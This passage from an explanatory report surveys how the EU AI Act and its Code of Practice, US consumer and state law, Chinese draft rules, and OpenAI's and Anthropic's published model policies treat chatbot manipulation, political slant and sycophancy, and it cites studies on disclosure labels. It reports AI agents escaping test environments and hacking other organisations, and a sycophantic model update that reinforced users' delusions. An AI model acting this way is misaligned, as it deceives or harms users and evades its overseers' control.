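The AI Act has separate rules for the most powerful models. Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is presumed to be one of them. Developers must test these models, report serious incidents, and reduce any "systemic" risks, meaning risks on the scale of the whole EU market. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

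Every developer who signs the code's safety chapter must assess four risks. One is harmful manipulation, which the code defines as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" among large populations or important decision-makers. The other three are cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

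The word "strategic" describes a hidden political campaign better than an accidental slant. But developers also have to look for other systemic risks, including risks to public mental health and democratic processes. The code's definition of deception covers any model behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs, and it doesn't mention intention. A developer could therefore treat an accidental slant as a systemic risk, but the code doesn't clearly require it.

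Developers who sign the code have to test what a model can do, what it tends to do and what effects it has, and include some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. The code lists large enough samples and statistical power among the signs of a sound evaluation. This supports Kowal and colleagues' criticism that Google drew conclusions about Gemini 3 Pro from too few people. Each developer also has to set its own risk levels for harmful manipulation, much as Google already does.

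After release, developers must keep monitoring the model and give independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless it is at least as safe as a model already assessed. Suggested methods include collecting users' feedback and supporting outside research, but none specifically involves surveying users' beliefs before and after an update.

The code's rule on updates is the most relevant to the GPT-4o case. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that seriously undermines its earlier safety case, it must complete a new risk assessment before releasing the change. The code gives further post-training that alters the model's tendencies as an example. But the rule applies only if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that its safety case no longer holds. In April 2025 OpenAI had only its testers' vague sense that something was off,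 so even if the code had existed then, OpenAI might have decided it didn't need a new assessment.

Developers must report a death linked to their model within 10 days of learning that the model was involved, and serious harm to someone's mental or physical health within 15 days. A user's psychotic episode could therefore be reportable, but a 2-point shift in opinion against congestion charges would not be, even among millions of people.

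The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the EU AI Act, but must prove in some other way that it does.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In the first major test of these powers, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October after their AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. The case does not concern persuasion. The Commission was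 still assessing the replies in early December, and formal investigations could begin that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### The United States

The main federal consumer protection law, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

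A chatbot that secretly promotes sponsored books while claiming to be neutral could well be deceptive. The law applies less clearly to a secret political slant, because Ruth isn't buying anything when she asks about the congestion charge. But if a company advertised its chatbot as objective and knowingly slanted its answers, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, could treat the advertising as deceptive. A company's published rules for its models might therefore have some legal force as promises to customers.

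In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the agency had also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Changes in users' opinions were not among the reported subjects, though the documents on safeguards could include information on how chatbots influence users.

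Several state laws come closer to the problem.

| State law | In force since | Main rule | Does it cover beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | 2019 | Bans bots that hide being artificial to deceive people about a purchase or a vote | Partly, but not if the bot discloses that it is one |
| California's privacy law, as amended | 2023 | Consent obtained through manipulative design doesn't count | No |
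| New York's companion law | November 2025 | Companion chatbots must remind users that they aren't human and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts | No |
| California's companion law (SB 243) | January 2026 | Similar duties, with extra protection for minors and a right to sue | No |
| Texas's AI law | January 2026 | Bans AI intentionally aimed at encouraging self-harm, violence or crime | No |

The companion laws could help a delusional user who also mentions suicide, but they don't require a chatbot to stop agreeing with the delusion. The Texas law depends on intent, so it wouldn't cover an update that accidentally made a chatbot sycophantic.

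In December 2026, the news site Transformer described three major federal proposals on advanced AI, none of which is law: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they focus mainly on dangerous capabilities, not changes in users' opinions. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This might not help Ruth, because she is a user, not a third party.

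A law against slanted political answers would also face a constitutional challenge. The First Amendment protects most political speech, and American courts haven't settled how far that protection extends to what a chatbot writes.

### China

The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules in December 2025 for AI services that imitate human personality and form emotional connections with users. The draft would ban providers from using manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps" to push users into unreasonable decisions. Providers couldn't design services with the goal of controlling users psychologically or making them addicted. They would also have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and assess a service's safety once it reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

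These details show what the regulator wanted at the draft stage, but they aren't a reliable guide to what providers must do now. The draft is broader than the European ban because it covers emotional manipulation without always requiring proof of significant harm. But the Chinese government also uses regulation to influence what people believe. Under rules in force since August 2023, public chatbots must uphold "core socialist values". A Chinese regulator may therefore object to one political slant while allowing or even requiring another.

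### What companies tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents describing how their models should behave. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised not to allow its models to be used for manipulation, "undermining human autonomy" or eroding participation in civic life. It also told models not to steer users with an agenda. A business could change a chatbot's style and focus, but it couldn't have the chatbot pose as neutral while secretly promoting an agenda. The car-park chain's instruction would probably have broken this rule, even though it might be legal under the AI Act. Businesses that broke OpenAI's policies could lose access to its models, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*.

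OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values. The most basic is faithfulness to what people intend, and the others include honesty and human agency. The new version relies more on the model's judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. This could help with sycophancy, since someone who asks for feedback usually wants to improve her work, whether or not she enjoys the answer. But it also makes violations harder to identify, because a broad value is open to more interpretations than a specific rule.

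Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, goes into more detail about fair and unfair methods. Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* quotes its rule that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive". Claude may appeal to emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and shouldn't exploit psychological weaknesses. Under the constitution's test, something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

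That test works well for deliberate manipulation but is less useful for an accidental slant, because a model can't disclose an influence it hasn't detected.

Under the constitution, Claude should by default give balanced information on political questions and not volunteer its own opinions on divisive issues. Businesses can adjust some of these defaults, but they can't direct Claude to manipulate users against the users' own interests. If the car-park chain used Claude, the chain might argue that mentioning the charge's real drawbacks doesn't harm customers. The constitution doesn't clearly settle this case, so the answer would depend on how one-sided the chatbot was and whether it pretended to be neutral.

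OpenAI and Anthropic both treat users' autonomy as important. OpenAI starts with what the user and the business want, within limits it sets, while Anthropic puts more weight on Claude's own honesty. Anthropic also points out that every copy of a model has the same tendencies, so a consistent mistake can add up across many conversations. This concern fits an accidental political slant better than any of the laws above do.

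### Does it help to tell people?

Many laws rely on disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI system. In the week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested disclosure in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*.

Researchers asked 1,500 British adults to each discuss one of 60 policies with the same chatbot, which argued for the policy. The researchers randomly varied what people saw beforehand.

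| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's side (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A label identifying AI | 13.1 points |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no meaningful difference, probably because it told people what they already knew. At least 98% of every group realised they had been talking to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one. Learning about the chatbot's aim and instructions halved the shift. People who saw this information also argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative.

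Participants didn't leave early, but they had to complete at least two rounds of messages. In ordinary life, some people would close the window as soon as they read that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, so the disclosure might protect people even more. But it might protect them less over time if they got used to it.

A secretive company is unlikely to reveal its chatbot's instructions unless the law forces it to. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. A general warning would be easier to require. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand told people that AI systems can follow instructions to persuade and may present information selectively.

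In their first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy, and the warning reduced the shift in their views by 1.8 points out of 100. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political topics. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points, just short of statistical significance. A version that also revealed which side the chatbot would argue for reduced it by 3.5 points, which was significant but not detectably better than the general warning. Combining both experiments and both kinds of warning, the researchers estimated that warnings reduced the shift by 48%, with a 95% interval from 37% to 60%.

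The two studies are fairly consistent. People gain little from learning that a chatbot is a machine, but they become more cautious when they learn that it may have a motive. They may not need to know the exact motive. If so, a warning on every chatbot could offer some protection even against companies that hide their chatbots' instructions.

A warning might also make people discount honest answers. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in overall trust in AI, but neither study tested whether a warning makes people reject good information from an even-handed chatbot. Both studies also dealt with deliberate persuasion about politics. In the shopping experiments described earlier, labelling sponsored books made no significant difference to what people bought.

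Disclosure helps even less with unintended influence. In April 2025, OpenAI couldn't have warned users how sycophantic its model was, because it hadn't measured this. It could have warned them that chatbots tend to agree too much, but the simulation by Chandra and colleagues suggests that users who know this can still spiral into false beliefs.

### Small effects on many people

Laws against manipulation usually require proof that someone suffered harm, and a small effect spread over many people is hard to prove in this way. Suppose a million users of a slanted chatbot vote in a referendum on the congestion charge. Without the slant, 500,000 would have voted against it. With the slant, 510,000 do. If nobody moved in the other direction, the chatbot changed 10,000 votes, which could decide a close referendum. But the chance that it changed the vote of any particular opponent is only

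10,000 ÷ 510,000 ≈ 2%.

Civil courts often require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. On these figures, none of the 510,000 opponents could meet that standard, even though the chatbot changed how 10,000 of them voted.

A regulator could look at the whole group instead. Article 5 covers harm to groups, and the guidelines allow for scale and cumulative effects. In the United States, a small harm to many people can be a substantial injury under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness. But the FTC mainly had money and health in mind. If a company overcharges a million customers by a dollar each, the loss is easy to add up, and everyone agrees it is a loss.

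To show that the 10,000 changed votes harmed the city, however, a regulator would have to decide that the congestion charge was a good idea, which few people would want it to do. It could instead argue that the chatbot harmed voters by distorting their judgement, whichever way they voted. It would then not have to take sides on the charge, but it would still have to show that the chatbot's answers were unfair and not just persuasive.

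Regulators could avoid some of these difficulties by requiring companies to compare users' beliefs under the old and new versions of a model and explain any large difference. Nobody would have to prove that a particular person was harmed or decide which side of a political question was right. The Code of Practice already requires developers to evaluate a model's effects when they assess harmful manipulation, so the AI Office could encourage such comparisons, though the code doesn't specifically require them.
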